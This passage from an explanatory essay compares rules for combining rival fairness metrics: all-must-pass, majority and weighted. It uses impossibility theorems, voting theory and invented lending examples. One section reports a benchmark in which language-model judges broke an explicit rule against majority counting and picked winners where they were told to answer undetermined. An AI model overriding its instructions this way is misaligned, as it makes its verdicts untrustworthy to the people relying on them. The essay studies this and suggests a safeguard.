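Two mixed results can also combine into a result that is not mixed, and the label "mixed" is not enough to tell when this happens. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line makes it both. Similarly, suppose a firm has two models, and fairness has two admissible readings. Model 1 passes only demographic parity and model 2 passes only predictive parity, so both are mixed. But "at least one of our models is fair" is true under each reading, and "both of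 our models are fair" is false under each. The firm could truthfully advertise the first statement without being able to name the fair model. A customer needs the verdict on each reading to learn that the fair model differs between readings. The same reasoning can also rank two mixed systems, since one with a larger margin than the other on every reading is fairer on all of them.

The parallel is imperfect. Fine distinguishes vagueness, where a word's meaning is incomplete, from ambiguity, where a word has more than one complete meaning. Demographic parity and predictive parity look more like two complete meanings of "fair". If "fair" is ambiguous, someone who asks whether a system is fair first needs to say which meaning they intend, and a single answer for all meanings may not help them much.

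The boundary of the mixed zone is also hard to set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, so a zone between true and false still needs a sharp line somewhere. Testers draw that line when they choose the list of readings. Fine later proposed a different theory of vagueness. These points don't affect the practical argument for the conjunctive rule, which depends only on people disagreeing about the readings and wanting a result they can all accept.

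### When no system can pass

Some readings conflict, so no realistic system can pass all of them exactly. Chouldechova (2017) showed this with one equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let p be a group's base rate, which for a lender is the share of applicants who would repay. FPR is the false positive rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people the model rejects among those who would repay. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved people who repay.

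As shares of the whole group, p(1 − FNR) would repay and get approval, and (1 − p)FPR would not repay but get approval anyway. So

PPV = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity makes PPV the same in both groups, and equal opportunity makes FNR the same, so only the term p/(1 − p) can still differ. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, and equalised odds fails. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that approves nobody who would default.

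A second invented lender has 1,000 applicants in each group. In group A, 500 would repay, and in group B, 300 would. The model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, so it approves 350 of the applicants who would repay in group A and 210 in group B. Because they make up 70% of approvals in each group, the model also approves 150 people in group A who would not repay, and 90 in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people who would not repay that the model approves, which is 150/500, or 0.30, in group A and 90/700, or 0.13, in group B.

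Chouldechova studied COMPAS using records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, then by the equation the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. A conjunctive rule that requires exact equality on both sides' readings in the COMPAS dispute would therefore also fail any imperfect replacement for the tool.

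*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 60% of the people in each group who score 0.6 turn out positive. The second is that positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that negative people do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

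The proof can be short. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of positive people and z that of negative people, the same in both groups. Then

p_A = p_A x + (1 − p_A) z

p_B = p_B x + (1 − p_B) z

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(x − z). If the base rates differ, x − z must equal 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0.

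In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) asked instead which readings can hold together. They took seven common definitions, including the four conditions behind the invented lender's readings (equal approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV), and required exact equality. Every pair can hold together, but only five of the 35 sets of three can, and no set of four can. Counting free numbers explains most of this. Once the base rates are fixed, two numbers describe a model's results in each group, so two groups have four free numbers. Each definition removes one, so four independent definitions leave none.

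Even when a model can satisfy every reading in a set, no useful model may be able to. One of the five sets combines demographic parity with equalised odds. When base rates differ, only a lottery like the hypothetical mortgage bank's preselection satisfies both, so a strict conjunctive rule on those readings would reject every useful model.

Other sets of criteria limit accuracy. With the COMPAS base rates that Defrance and De Bie use (43% for white defendants and 54% for Black defendants), their formulas imply that a model with predictive parity and equal false positive rates can be at most about 81% accurate for Black defendants. The limit disappears if the model makes no false positives. A model with very few would come close to meeting both criteria, which suggests that part of the conflict comes from requiring exact equality.

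### What tolerances change

Real thresholds are above zero, and this changes the picture a good deal. Here are three versions of the second lender's model, with a threshold of 0.10 for every reading:

| Version | True positive rate (A, B) | False positive rate (A, B) | PPV (A, B) | Approval rate (A, B) | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70%, 70% | 30%, 13% | 70%, 70% | 50%, 30% | −1.0 |
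| 50 more bad loans in group B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 20% | 70%, 60% | 50%, 35% | −0.5 |
| Better predictions | 65%, 75% | 20%, 15% | 76%, 68% | 42.5%, 33% | 0 |

The third version passes all four readings, even though the base rates are 20 points apart. In the more troubling second version, the lender approves 50 extra people in group B who will not repay, and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy falls from 76% to 73.5%, and those 50 people get loans they can't afford. But the model now passes equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity, the last two exactly at the threshold, and its worst margin improves from −1.0 to −0.5. Both rules depend only on gaps, so a lender can improve its result by serving one group worse. Testers should publish the error rates next to any such result.

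How much a tolerance helps depends on its size relative to the difference in base rates. For a yes-or-no decision, Smola and Smola show that

(gap in approval rates) + (larger gap in error rates) ≥ (difference in base rates) × |TPR − FPR|

where TPR is the true positive rate. The last term measures how well the model separates good applicants from bad ones, with 0 for a lottery and 1 for perfect prediction. If base rates differ by 0.20 and both thresholds are 0.02, the term cannot exceed 0.2, so only a poor model can pass. If both thresholds are 0.10, the inequality imposes no limit.

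Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found the same dependence for a different set of readings: equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal accuracy. With a tolerance γ and a difference in base rates Δ, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the three tolerances is

4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

For Δ = 0.20, the share is 19% at a tolerance of 0.01 and 75% at 0.05. When they replaced accuracy with PPV, they found no such formula, so they counted solutions on a grid. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.10. These results are consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved that approximate compliance requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Many ordinary cases meet that condition when the threshold is 5 or 10 points.

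Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections of people that would meet all three tolerances. For loan defaults in Taiwan, compared by sex, they found one at every selection size. For a Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4% for female and 11% for male students, they found none. For travel times in New York, compared by race, they found such selections when selecting between 5% and 55% of people, even though base rates differed by up to 21 points. The difference in base rates between groups matters, but compliance is also easier when the rates are near 50%.

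These results show what is possible in principle, and a developer may do worse. The search picked people using their true outcomes, which no real model can do. Even though a suitable selection exists, a model may not be able to find it from the information in an application form.

An earlier attempt to build such models had mixed success. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) adjusted a finished model's scores to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. They divided the scores into bands and measured the largest gap in any band. In one comparison on test data, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.021 to 0.011 and the equalised odds gap from 0.033 to 0.014, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the predictive parity gap rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.155. In another comparison, the predictive parity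 gap fell only from 0.109 to 0.099. The demographic parity and equalised odds gaps are small partly because each band holds a small share of the people, so they are not comparable with a threshold of 0.10 for overall approval rates.

Another route is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) constructs decision rules under which equal error rates and predictive parity both hold because people respond to the incentives the rules create. By Chouldechova's equation, outside the extreme cases, this can happen only if the responses make the base rates equal. That may help a policy designer, but an auditor has to take the base rates as they are.

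Testers can check in advance whether all the readings on a list can be met together. A method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) either certifies that adjusting a given model can meet all the tolerances or finds the smallest relaxation that would make this possible. If every tolerance has to grow by a factor of 1.4, the best achievable worst-case margin is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. A system that scores −0.5 is then close to the best achievable result, which reporting only "fail" would not show.

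### Testing every reading on a sample

When the test file is only a sample, the suitable method for these rules is an intersection-union test. The testers start by assuming that the system violates at least one reading. They test each reading separately at the 5% level and issue a certificate only if every test shows compliance. The statistician Roger Berger applied this method in 1982 to acceptance sampling, where a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets several quality standards.

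No correction for multiple tests is necessary. Suppose the system violates predictive parity. To get a certificate, it has to pass the predictive parity test, which a violator does at most 5% of the time. The other tests can only reduce this chance. The argument works for any number of readings, whether or not their results are correlated. The 95% intervals for the first invented lender were therefore stricter than necessary, because a test at the 5% level needs only a 90% interval that lies entirely within the threshold.

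The cost falls on systems that do comply. If each test has 90% power, meaning that it recognises a compliant system 90% of the time, five independent tests all succeed with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59

If a system must pass on every reading and each test has 90% power, five independent tests would certify a truly compliant system only 59% of the time, and ten would do so only 35% of the time. Correlation between the tests changes the figure for five readings, but it stays between 50% and 90%. To certify a compliant system 90% of the time, each of five independent tests needs a power of about 98%, which takes nearly 60% more data, so long lists of readings favour developers who can afford large tests.

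Most compliant systems that miss a certificate should be recorded as undetermined, since the data did not show a violation. Declaring a fail requires more care than declaring a pass, because one failed reading is enough to fail the system. If a system sits exactly at the threshold on five independent readings, and testers test each one for a violation at the 5% level, they will wrongly find at least one violation 23% of the time. A correction for multiple tests is therefore appropriate when declaring a fail.

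### Does one eccentric reading get a veto?

Adding a reading can lower the smallest margin but never raise it, so anyone who can add readings can block a certificate. If a campaigner persuaded the lender's auditors to require equal approval rates in every postal district, the lender would almost certainly fail, however well it did on the other four readings.

A single reading can block a pass only after those responsible have admitted it, which partly answers the objection. If the postal-district reading is eccentric, they should reject it and record why. If they can find no good reason to reject it, it is a legitimate interpretation of fairness, and a lender that fails it should not claim to be fair without qualification. Under the worst-case rule, the score is also reported with the reading that produced it, so people who think little of that reading can discount the result.

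This answer leaves the argument to the people who control the list of readings, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between respectable readings. Predictive parity and equalised odds are both mainstream, but no useful system can satisfy both when the thresholds are tight and the base rates are far apart. A fail then reflects the list more than the system, and the testers should report this.

Whether a veto is acceptable also depends on how the result will be used. Withholding a public claim of fairness does little harm, so a veto is acceptable there. Blocking a system from use is different, because some other process will make the decisions instead. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. A loan officer with imperfect judgement would fail the same conflicting readings, and a rule that tests only the new system leaves that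 officer in place by default. Anyone who uses these rules to decide on deployment should apply the same readings to the existing process and compare the two sets of margins.

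## Counting readings: the majority rule

The majority rule requires a system to pass on more than half of the admissible readings. It is one version of the "at least k of n" rule, where n is the number of readings and k is the minimum number the system must pass. With four readings, a simple majority means k = 3. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two thirds. Setting k = n gives the conjunctive rule.

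The rule can also produce a score, which is the k-th largest margin. The system passes when this score is at least zero. The first invented lender's margins are 0.7, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.1, so its majority score is −0.5, compared with −1.1 under the worst-case rule. With an odd number of readings, the majority score is the median margin.

If some verdicts are undetermined, the system passes when its passes alone reach k. It fails when its passes and undetermined verdicts together fall short of k. Otherwise, the result is undetermined. For example, a lender might fail demographic parity, pass predictive parity and lack the data for equal opportunity and equalised odds. It would fail the conjunctive rule outright, but its majority result would be undetermined, because passing both of the undetermined readings would give it three passes out of four.

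The R package described in *fairmodels* (Wiśniewski and Biecek, 2022) prints counts such as "lm passes 4/5 metrics". *How to easily check if your Machine Learning model is fair?* (Wiśniewski, 2020) describes a related module in the Python package dalex that draws a conclusion from the count. A model is fair if no metric is outside the limits and not fair if two or more are. If one is outside, the model "cannot be called fair" but is not necessarily unfair. This rule is much stricter than requiring a majority of five metrics to pass, which allows two failures. In Wiśniewski's example, a credit model failed only on false positive rates, so the module left the decision to the user. He thought the model was unfair because of which metric had failed, which the count leaves out.

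### The case for counting

Counting uses only the verdicts, so it doesn't require choosing weights or putting the margins on a common scale. It also means that failing a single reading can't block a certificate. For example, a lender that fails only the campaigner's postal-district reading still passes four out of five.

These advantages are smaller than they look. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that choosing the majority of several criteria gives each criterion the same weight. A tester who counts readings should therefore state that they have chosen to weight every reading on the list equally.

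Because the majority rule ignores the scale of the margins, it can also certify a system that fails one reading badly and reject one that fails two narrowly. Suppose system X passes two of three readings with margins of 0.02 and fails the third at −3, a gap of four times the threshold. System Y fails two readings at −0.02 and passes the third at 0.9. The rule certifies X but not Y, although few people who saw the margins would prefer X.

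Counting does not always resolve conflicts between readings either. When base rates differ, no model can exactly meet four of Defrance and De Bie's seven definitions. Four is a majority of seven, so a majority rule applied to that list would fail every model, as the conjunctive rule would.

The statistics become less convenient too. Suppose a system complies with two of four readings and lies just beyond the threshold on the other two. If testers test each reading at the 5% level and certify on three passes, one false pass is enough. With independent tests, the chance of a wrongful certificate can approach

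1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

To keep it at 5%, the testers can test each reading at 5% / (n − k + 1), which is 2.5% here. Under the conjunctive rule the divisor is 1, so no correction is needed.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, in 1785. Suppose a jury has to answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each juror is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the jurors' chances of being right are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

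p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, that is about 65%. A majority of 101 such jurors would be right about 98% of the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the jury grows.

The jury theorem is about repeated attempts to find out one fact, so it doesn't show that five readings are better than three, or that a majority of readings is good evidence that a system is fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem needs a correct answer that exists independently of the vote, and that an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. Demographic parity and predictive parity are different standards, so when the invented lender fails one and passes the other, neither verdict is a mistake that the other readings could outvote. The theorem does apply once someone has resolved the ambiguity, but here that means choosing one reading, which leaves only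 one verdict.

A defender of counting could reply that there is a deeper fact about whether the system is fair, and that each reading is an imperfect indicator of it. This position is respectable, but the readings would still have to satisfy Condorcet's conditions.

One common version of the theorem requires each voter to be right more than half the time whichever answer is true. Two readings that never both pass can't both meet this requirement, because when the system really is fair, at most one of them gives the right verdict. Predictive parity and equalised odds conflict in this way for any useful system when thresholds are tight and base rates are far apart.

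Independence fails as well. Some verdicts are logically linked, such as those on equal opportunity and equalised odds, and all the verdicts come from the same test file. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption requires that nothing after the truth itself influences all the votes. But jurors in a courtroom also share the evidence, and a larger jury won't correct misleading evidence. Similarly, if a lender's test file leaves out an important group of customers, all the verdicts can be wrong together, however many readings the testers add.

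Even when voters are independent, the best rule generally weights them by their competence, as Dietrich and Spiekermann report in a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*. A simple majority is optimal when the voters are equally competent and the two options are symmetrical. Nobody has measured how competently each reading detects a deeper fairness, and it isn't clear how anyone could.

The theorem fits better when several judges apply one reading, for instance to decide whether a disclosure was adequate, because they all answer the same question and their errors may partly cancel out. Language models are weak candidates for such a jury, though, because they tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which one model had been confidently wrong. Three language models gave 252 verdicts, and 242 repeated the wrong answer. The median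 of the three repeated it in 82 of the 84 cases. Cases selected for a confident error may be unusually misleading, so the overlap on ordinary cases could be smaller. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested which responses containing advertising people prefer. A majority of eight language models matched the human answer only about half the time, with ties as a third option, and a single smaller model trained on human preferences did better.

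Another justification for majority voting is that it respects the voters, but this is a reason to poll people rather than count readings. If most of a lender's customers favour demographic parity and a few specialists favour three other readings, counting readings can give the specialists' view a majority over the customers'.

### How a near-copy changes the result

The first invented lender passes two of its four readings. Suppose someone adds "equal false negative rates", which compares the shares of good applicants the model rejects. Those shares are 20% in group A and 25% in group B, a gap of 0.05. Equal opportunity compares the shares of good applicants the model approves, which differ by the same amount, so the lender is bound to pass the new reading too. A critic could respond by adding "equal rejection rates", which duplicates demographic parity in the same way.

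| Readings on the list | Passes | Majority result | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 2 of 4 | fail | −1.1 |
| With equal false negative rates | 3 of 5 | pass | −1.1 |
| With equal rejection rates as well | 3 of 6 | fail | −1.1 |

Every row uses the same model and the same 200 applicants. The majority result changes twice, but the worst-case score stays the same because a copy cannot lower the smallest margin.

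A system that passes p of n readings gains a majority when someone adds more than n − 2p copies of a reading it passes. A lender that passes one reading out of four needs three copies. So a developer whose system passes at least one reading can produce a majority if nobody controls the list of readings.

Grouping duplicate metrics in advance removes exact copies such as these, but near-copies are harder to handle. Measuring repayment at 12 months and at 24 months could give two versions of predictive parity that nearly always agree, yet a lender could defend counting both. Toolkits don't settle how many versions to count. *Fair Enough* (2021) reported 16 metrics in Fairlearn and 45 in AI Fairness 360. A majority of either list would partly reflect how many variants of each reading the programmers had included.

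Including an ordinary reading, such as accuracy, can also change the majority verdict. A University of Warsaw course notebook, *Materials towards Homework 6* (pbiecek and hbaniecki, 2022), tests models that predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It describes four fairness metrics, but its output also shows a ratio for accuracy. With limits of 0.66 and 1.515 on the ratio between women and men, one model passes two of the four metrics and is also within the limits on accuracy. Under a majority rule, it would pass with accuracy included (three out of five) but not without it (two out of four), even though it predicts survival 2.5 times as often for women as for men. Under the dalex rule, the model is "not fair" either way, because it fails two metrics.

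### The discursive dilemma

Majority verdicts can also contradict each other when compliance has several parts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one accepts only that the defendant's conduct would have broken it. A majority accepts each point, but only one of the three judges considers the defendant liable.

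The same thing can happen with readings. Suppose a lender complies only if it treats each of two minority groups, A and B, fairly compared with its other customers.

| Reading | Group A | Group B | Complies (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | pass | pass | yes |
| Equal opportunity | pass | fail | no |
| Predictive parity | fail | pass | no |
| Majority | pass | pass | no |

If the testers count group by group, the lender treats both A and B fairly and so complies, but if they count the verdicts in the last column, it doesn't. With three minority groups, the lender could fail a different group under each reading. Every group would then have two passes out of three, yet the lender would comply under no reading.

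List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority rule. Applied to readings, their result covers any rule that works for every consistent pattern of verdicts, treats all readings alike, and treats all questions alike. No such rule can always produce an answer to every question while keeping each answer consistent with the others and with what follows from them.

Testers therefore have to give something up, most simply by deciding in advance which question to settle by counting. Counting each reading's verdict on the whole system seems better for a certificate, because counting by group can approve a system that complies under few readings or none. But testers will then have the awkward task of explaining why they refused a certificate when most readings favour the lender on each group taken separately. A regulator that wants a separate finding for each group could reasonably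 count by group, as long as it does not present the combined findings as a majority's view of the whole system.

The problem cannot arise if testers can put an odd number of readings in a line so that, on every question, the passes are all on one side and the fails all on the other. The majority then always matches the verdicts under the middle reading, which are consistent. Readings that run from lenient to strict meet this condition, but no order of the three readings in the table does.

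A high enough supermajority also prevents contradictions. For r linked questions, List and Pettit give a threshold of more than (r − 1)/r of the votes. The lender's case has three questions (group A, group B and both), so an answer needs more than two thirds. With three readings, this means all three, and the lender would get no answer to any question. With nine readings, it means seven. If the lender passes on group A under seven of the nine and on group B under seven, it may pass on both under as few as five. Five is too few for a direct finding that it passes on both, although this follows from the other two findings. The testers can accept that conclusion, but then they no longer treat all three questions alike.

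### When language models count without permission

Organisations increasingly ask a language model to weigh several criteria and give one answer. Pan and colleagues built a test, TradeoffBench, to see what models do when the criteria conflict and the instructions give no way to resolve it. The judge models compared pairs of responses on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main experiment, the prompt specified which response was better on each criterion, or that the two were equal, so the judges didn't have to read the responses.

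Under the prompt's rules, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must call the result undetermined. Judges may not infer weights or priorities or use a majority rule.

Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, made no errors on the 2,855 pairs without a conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with one, they still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the positions of the two responses. In 577 cases a model chose the same response both times, and it was always the one that was better on more criteria. No model did this when the criteria were evenly split.

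This is good evidence that the models' stable choices followed the forbidden rule, but it doesn't show that they were internally counting votes. The 577 choices are not independent, because the same pairs recur across models. Many other choices depended on position. For example, one model picked whichever response was in a given position on 766 pairs.

Turning reasoning on nearly removed the problem. Three models, two of them from the original six, broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments on conflicting criteria, and they answered every case without a conflict correctly. But reasoning does not make up for leaving the rule out of the instructions. When GPT-6.1-sol read the actual responses and had the explicit rule, it never chose a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. Without the rule, it chose one 176 times, and in 119 of those it did not state how it had weighed the criteria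 against each other.

The judges compared responses rather than deciding whether a system complied with several readings of a value, so the results apply to compliance verdicts only by analogy. The analogy is close enough to justify an easy precaution. If a language model assesses the readings, testers can have it return a separate verdict for each one and apply the chosen rule themselves in a line or two of code.

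## Weighting readings into one score

Counting gives every reading the same influence and ignores the size of the margins. The weighted rule changes both. Each reading i gets a weight wᵢ of zero or more, the weights add up to 1, and the system's score is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

The system passes if S ≥ 0. Because each margin is (t − d) / t, this is the same as requiring

w₁d₁/t₁ + w₂d₂/t₂ + … + wₙdₙ/tₙ ≤ 1

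So testers set the influence of a gap twice, once through the weight and once through the threshold.

The second formula also shows how much compensation the rule allows. If a system has no gap on the other readings, its gap on reading i can reach tᵢ/wᵢ. With four readings, equal weights and a threshold of 0.10, this limit is 0.40. A lender could approve 90% of one group and 50% of another and still pass if the other three gaps were zero.

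Testers who dislike this could count every positive margin as zero, so that beating a threshold earns no credit. But then any single failure makes the score negative, which is the conjunctive rule again. A less drastic option is to set a floor, such as requiring every margin to be at least −0.5 whatever the total. With that floor, the first invented lender, which has a margin of −1.1 on demographic parity, would fail under any weights.

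### What a weight can mean

A weight of 0.3 on predictive parity could mean that an auditor is 30% sure this is the correct reading of fairness, that the harm behind predictive parity accounts for 30% of what matters, or that 30% of people hold this reading. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

If weights express confidence, averaging the verdicts is more natural than averaging the margins. The total weight of the readings a system passes is then the auditor's probability that the system is fair. An auditor who gives 0.4 to equal opportunity and 0.3 to predictive parity should be 70% confident that the invented lender is fair. Averaging the margins works only if they are comparable across readings. Weights can express confidence only if one reading is correct, so they can't do so for someone who thinks "fair" has several legitimate meanings.

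If weights express the importance of a harm, all the readings can be legitimate at once. Equal opportunity concerns creditworthy people whom the lender turns away, while equal false positive rates concern loans that people cannot repay. Evidence about consequences is relevant to the weights. For example, equal opportunity should get less weight if rejected applicants can easily borrow elsewhere. Averaging the margins is reasonable if the harm grows roughly in proportion to the gap, but readings that measure the same harm should share its weight. Otherwise a gap in true positive rates counts twice, under both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

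If a reading's weight represents how many people support it, the lender can set the weights with a poll. The total weight of the readings the lender satisfies is then the share of people who would call the lender fair by their own standard. This respects the views of the people polled, but a reading that protects a small minority may have few supporters because few people need that protection.

Here are three invented sets of weights for the first lender, whose margins are −1.1, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.7:

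| Meaning of the weights | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' confidence | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Importance of the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.30 |
| Customers' support | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.54 |

The lender passes with the first set and fails with the other two. If committee members each choose weights and then average them, they may be mixing answers to different questions, so they should agree on the question first. They can combine confidence and importance by multiplying them, since an unlikely reading that involves a grave harm may deserve as much weight as a likely reading that involves a minor one.

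### Strict priorities

Some people would refuse to trade one reading against another. They could use a strict priority, or lexicographic, ordering, which ranks systems by the most important reading and uses the next one only to break ties. If demographic parity comes first and equal opportunity second, a system with gaps of 0.050 and 0.30 beats one with gaps of 0.051 and 0.01.

No fixed weights reproduce a strict ordering that puts demographic parity first. However heavily demographic parity is weighted, a large enough advantage on equal opportunity can outweigh a tiny advantage on demographic parity. But measured gaps are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict ordering equal opportunity would rarely affect the result.

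Requiring a pass on one reading is more practical. A regulator might require every lender to pass equal opportunity, on the ground that creditworthy applicants have a right to equal treatment, and weight only the remaining readings. Pan and colleagues point out that vetoes and lexicographic priorities need rules of their own, because a weighted sum always lets a high score offset a low one.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the case for adding

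*Aggregating Measures of Accuracy and Fairness in Prediction Algorithms* (Kinney, 2025) gives an argument for adding the readings up instead of combining them in some other way. The argument is based on a theorem about combining the preferences of different people, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Kinney applies the theorem to one person who cares about several measures of accuracy and fairness and wants a single overall value for each algorithm.

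The argument has three premises:

1. For each measure, a utility function describes how good the person finds each possible result. It can level off if improvements beyond some point matter little.
2. When results are uncertain, the person ranks the options by expected utility, both on each measure and overall.
3. If two uncertain prospects have the same expected utility on every measure taken separately, they have the same overall value.

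It follows that the overall value has the form

V = a + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where the u terms are the utilities and a is a constant.

Most of the work is done by the third premise, as a small example shows. Take two readings, with a utility of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Under prospect X, a coin toss decides whether the system passes both readings or neither. Under prospect Y, the toss decides whether it passes only reading 1 or only reading 2. Each reading has a 50% chance of a pass under both prospects, so the premise requires X and Y to be equally good:

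V(1,1) + V(0,0) = V(1,0) + V(0,1)

Rearranging gives V(1,1) − V(0,1) = V(1,0) − V(0,0). A pass on reading 1 therefore adds the same value whether or not the system passes reading 2. The conjunctive rule violates this condition. If passing both readings is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0, X is worth 0.5 and Y is worth 0.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve object to premises of this kind. Two prospects may look equally good in advance on every measure, even though only one risks a terrible result on some measure. Kinney accepts that this matters when the utilities represent the well-being of real people, because a gain to one person does not cancel a loss to another. But he replies that a measure is not a person. Someone who cared only about equal opportunity would be a fiction invented for the argument, so a bad result for that person would wrong nobody.

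How well this reply works for rival readings of one value depends on what the weights mean. It is weakest when the weights express support, because real people hold the readings and Kinney's own concession then applies. It is stronger when the weights express confidence, because if every reading that an auditor takes seriously ranks two prospects equally, it is hard to see what could make one better. But the auditor still needs a common scale for utilities under different readings, which the theorem does not supply. Weights that express harm come closest to Kinney's case of one person with several concerns. Even then, a lender turns away real creditworthy applicants, and a better result for other people does not compensate them.

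The third premise also excludes any special value in a result that everyone accepts. A regulator who wants a certificate that no party can dispute has good reason to prefer X, which offers a 50% chance of one, to Y, which offers none. The theorem cannot show that this preference is mistaken, because the premise already rules it out.

Kinney does allow for interactions between measures, since the theorem holds for any set of utility functions, including ones that depend on several measures at once. But this makes the conclusion much weaker, because one of those functions could be the smallest margin, and a linear combination that gives it all the weight is the worst-case rule.

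The theorem also allows zero or negative weights, because the third premise concerns only prospects that are equally good. To guarantee positive weights, we have to add the plausible premise that a system is better if it does better on one reading and the same on the others.

Setting a pass mark is a bigger problem. Kinney stresses that the overall value is for comparing algorithms and that its size means very little for a single algorithm. The constant a can be any number, so the theorem doesn't set zero, or any other score, as the point at which a system becomes acceptable. A buyer can use the argument as it stands to choose between two systems, but a certifier has to justify the pass mark separately.

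The choice of utility functions matters as much as the choice of weights. In Kinney's illustration with the COMPAS data, changing only the utility curve for equal opportunity changed which weighting gave the tool its highest value. He leaves both choices to moral and political debate.

### Letting stakeholders set the weights

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose a way to bring that debate into model design. They build eight readings of fairness from three choices: whether to compare individuals or groups, whether to accept existing differences between groups as legitimate or treat them as the result of systemic inequality, and whether to look at everyone or only at people who truly belong in the positive class. Each reading is measured by a ratio, as in the 80% rule, with 1 meaning parity. Stakeholders weight the readings, and the model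 is then trained for low prediction error and a high weighted sum of ratios, so the weights affect how the model is built rather than how a finished model is scored.

One case study uses COMPAS and two imagined stakeholders. Public safety advocates want similar treatment for individuals of similar risk, and civil rights organisations want equal outcomes across groups. As the public safety weight fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and the civil rights weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the public safety ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and the civil rights ratio rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

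With equal weights, the ratios were 0.70 and 0.92. Their average of 0.81 would exceed a pass mark of 0.8, even though the model falls short of that mark by 0.1 on the public safety reading. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted average is 0.77, so the model that does best on the public safety reading would fail. Using the same weights to train and judge a model can therefore produce odd verdicts, and it would be better to judge each ratio separately.

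The researchers based the stakeholders' preferences on their own reading of the literature and have yet to run studies with real users. The reported accuracy on COMPAS is above 92%, far higher than the roughly two-thirds that models usually reach on these data, so the exact figures deserve caution.

In a few cases, including COMPAS, raising the weight on a group reading close to 1 made the model worse on both that reading and the other. People who negotiate only over weights may therefore not get the results they wanted, so they should see what each set of weights produces before agreeing to one.

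### The Bias Index and the Fairness Score

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, designed a score specifically for certification. For one protected attribute, such as sex, the Bias Index is the root mean square departure from the ideal:

BI = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

Here dⱼ is the departure of metric j from its ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. For a system with k protected attributes, the Fairness Score is

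FS = 1 − √[(BI₁² + BI₂² + … + BIₖ²) / k]

A perfectly fair system has a Fairness Score of 1. The paper recommends a tolerance of 10%, so a system counts as unbiased for an attribute if its Bias Index for that attribute is at most 0.1, and as fair if its Fairness Score is at least 0.9. The formulas weight all squared departures equally.

The experiments in the paper use five metrics. Two of them, a difference and a ratio, compare the groups' rates of favourable outcomes in the training data. The other three use the model's predictions: the gap in true positive rates, the gap in false positive rates, and the average of those two gaps. Suppose the first invented lender's training data have the same repayment rates as its test file, 60% in group A and 40% in group B:

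| Metric | Departure | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in repayment rates | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Ratio of repayment rates | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| True positive rates | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
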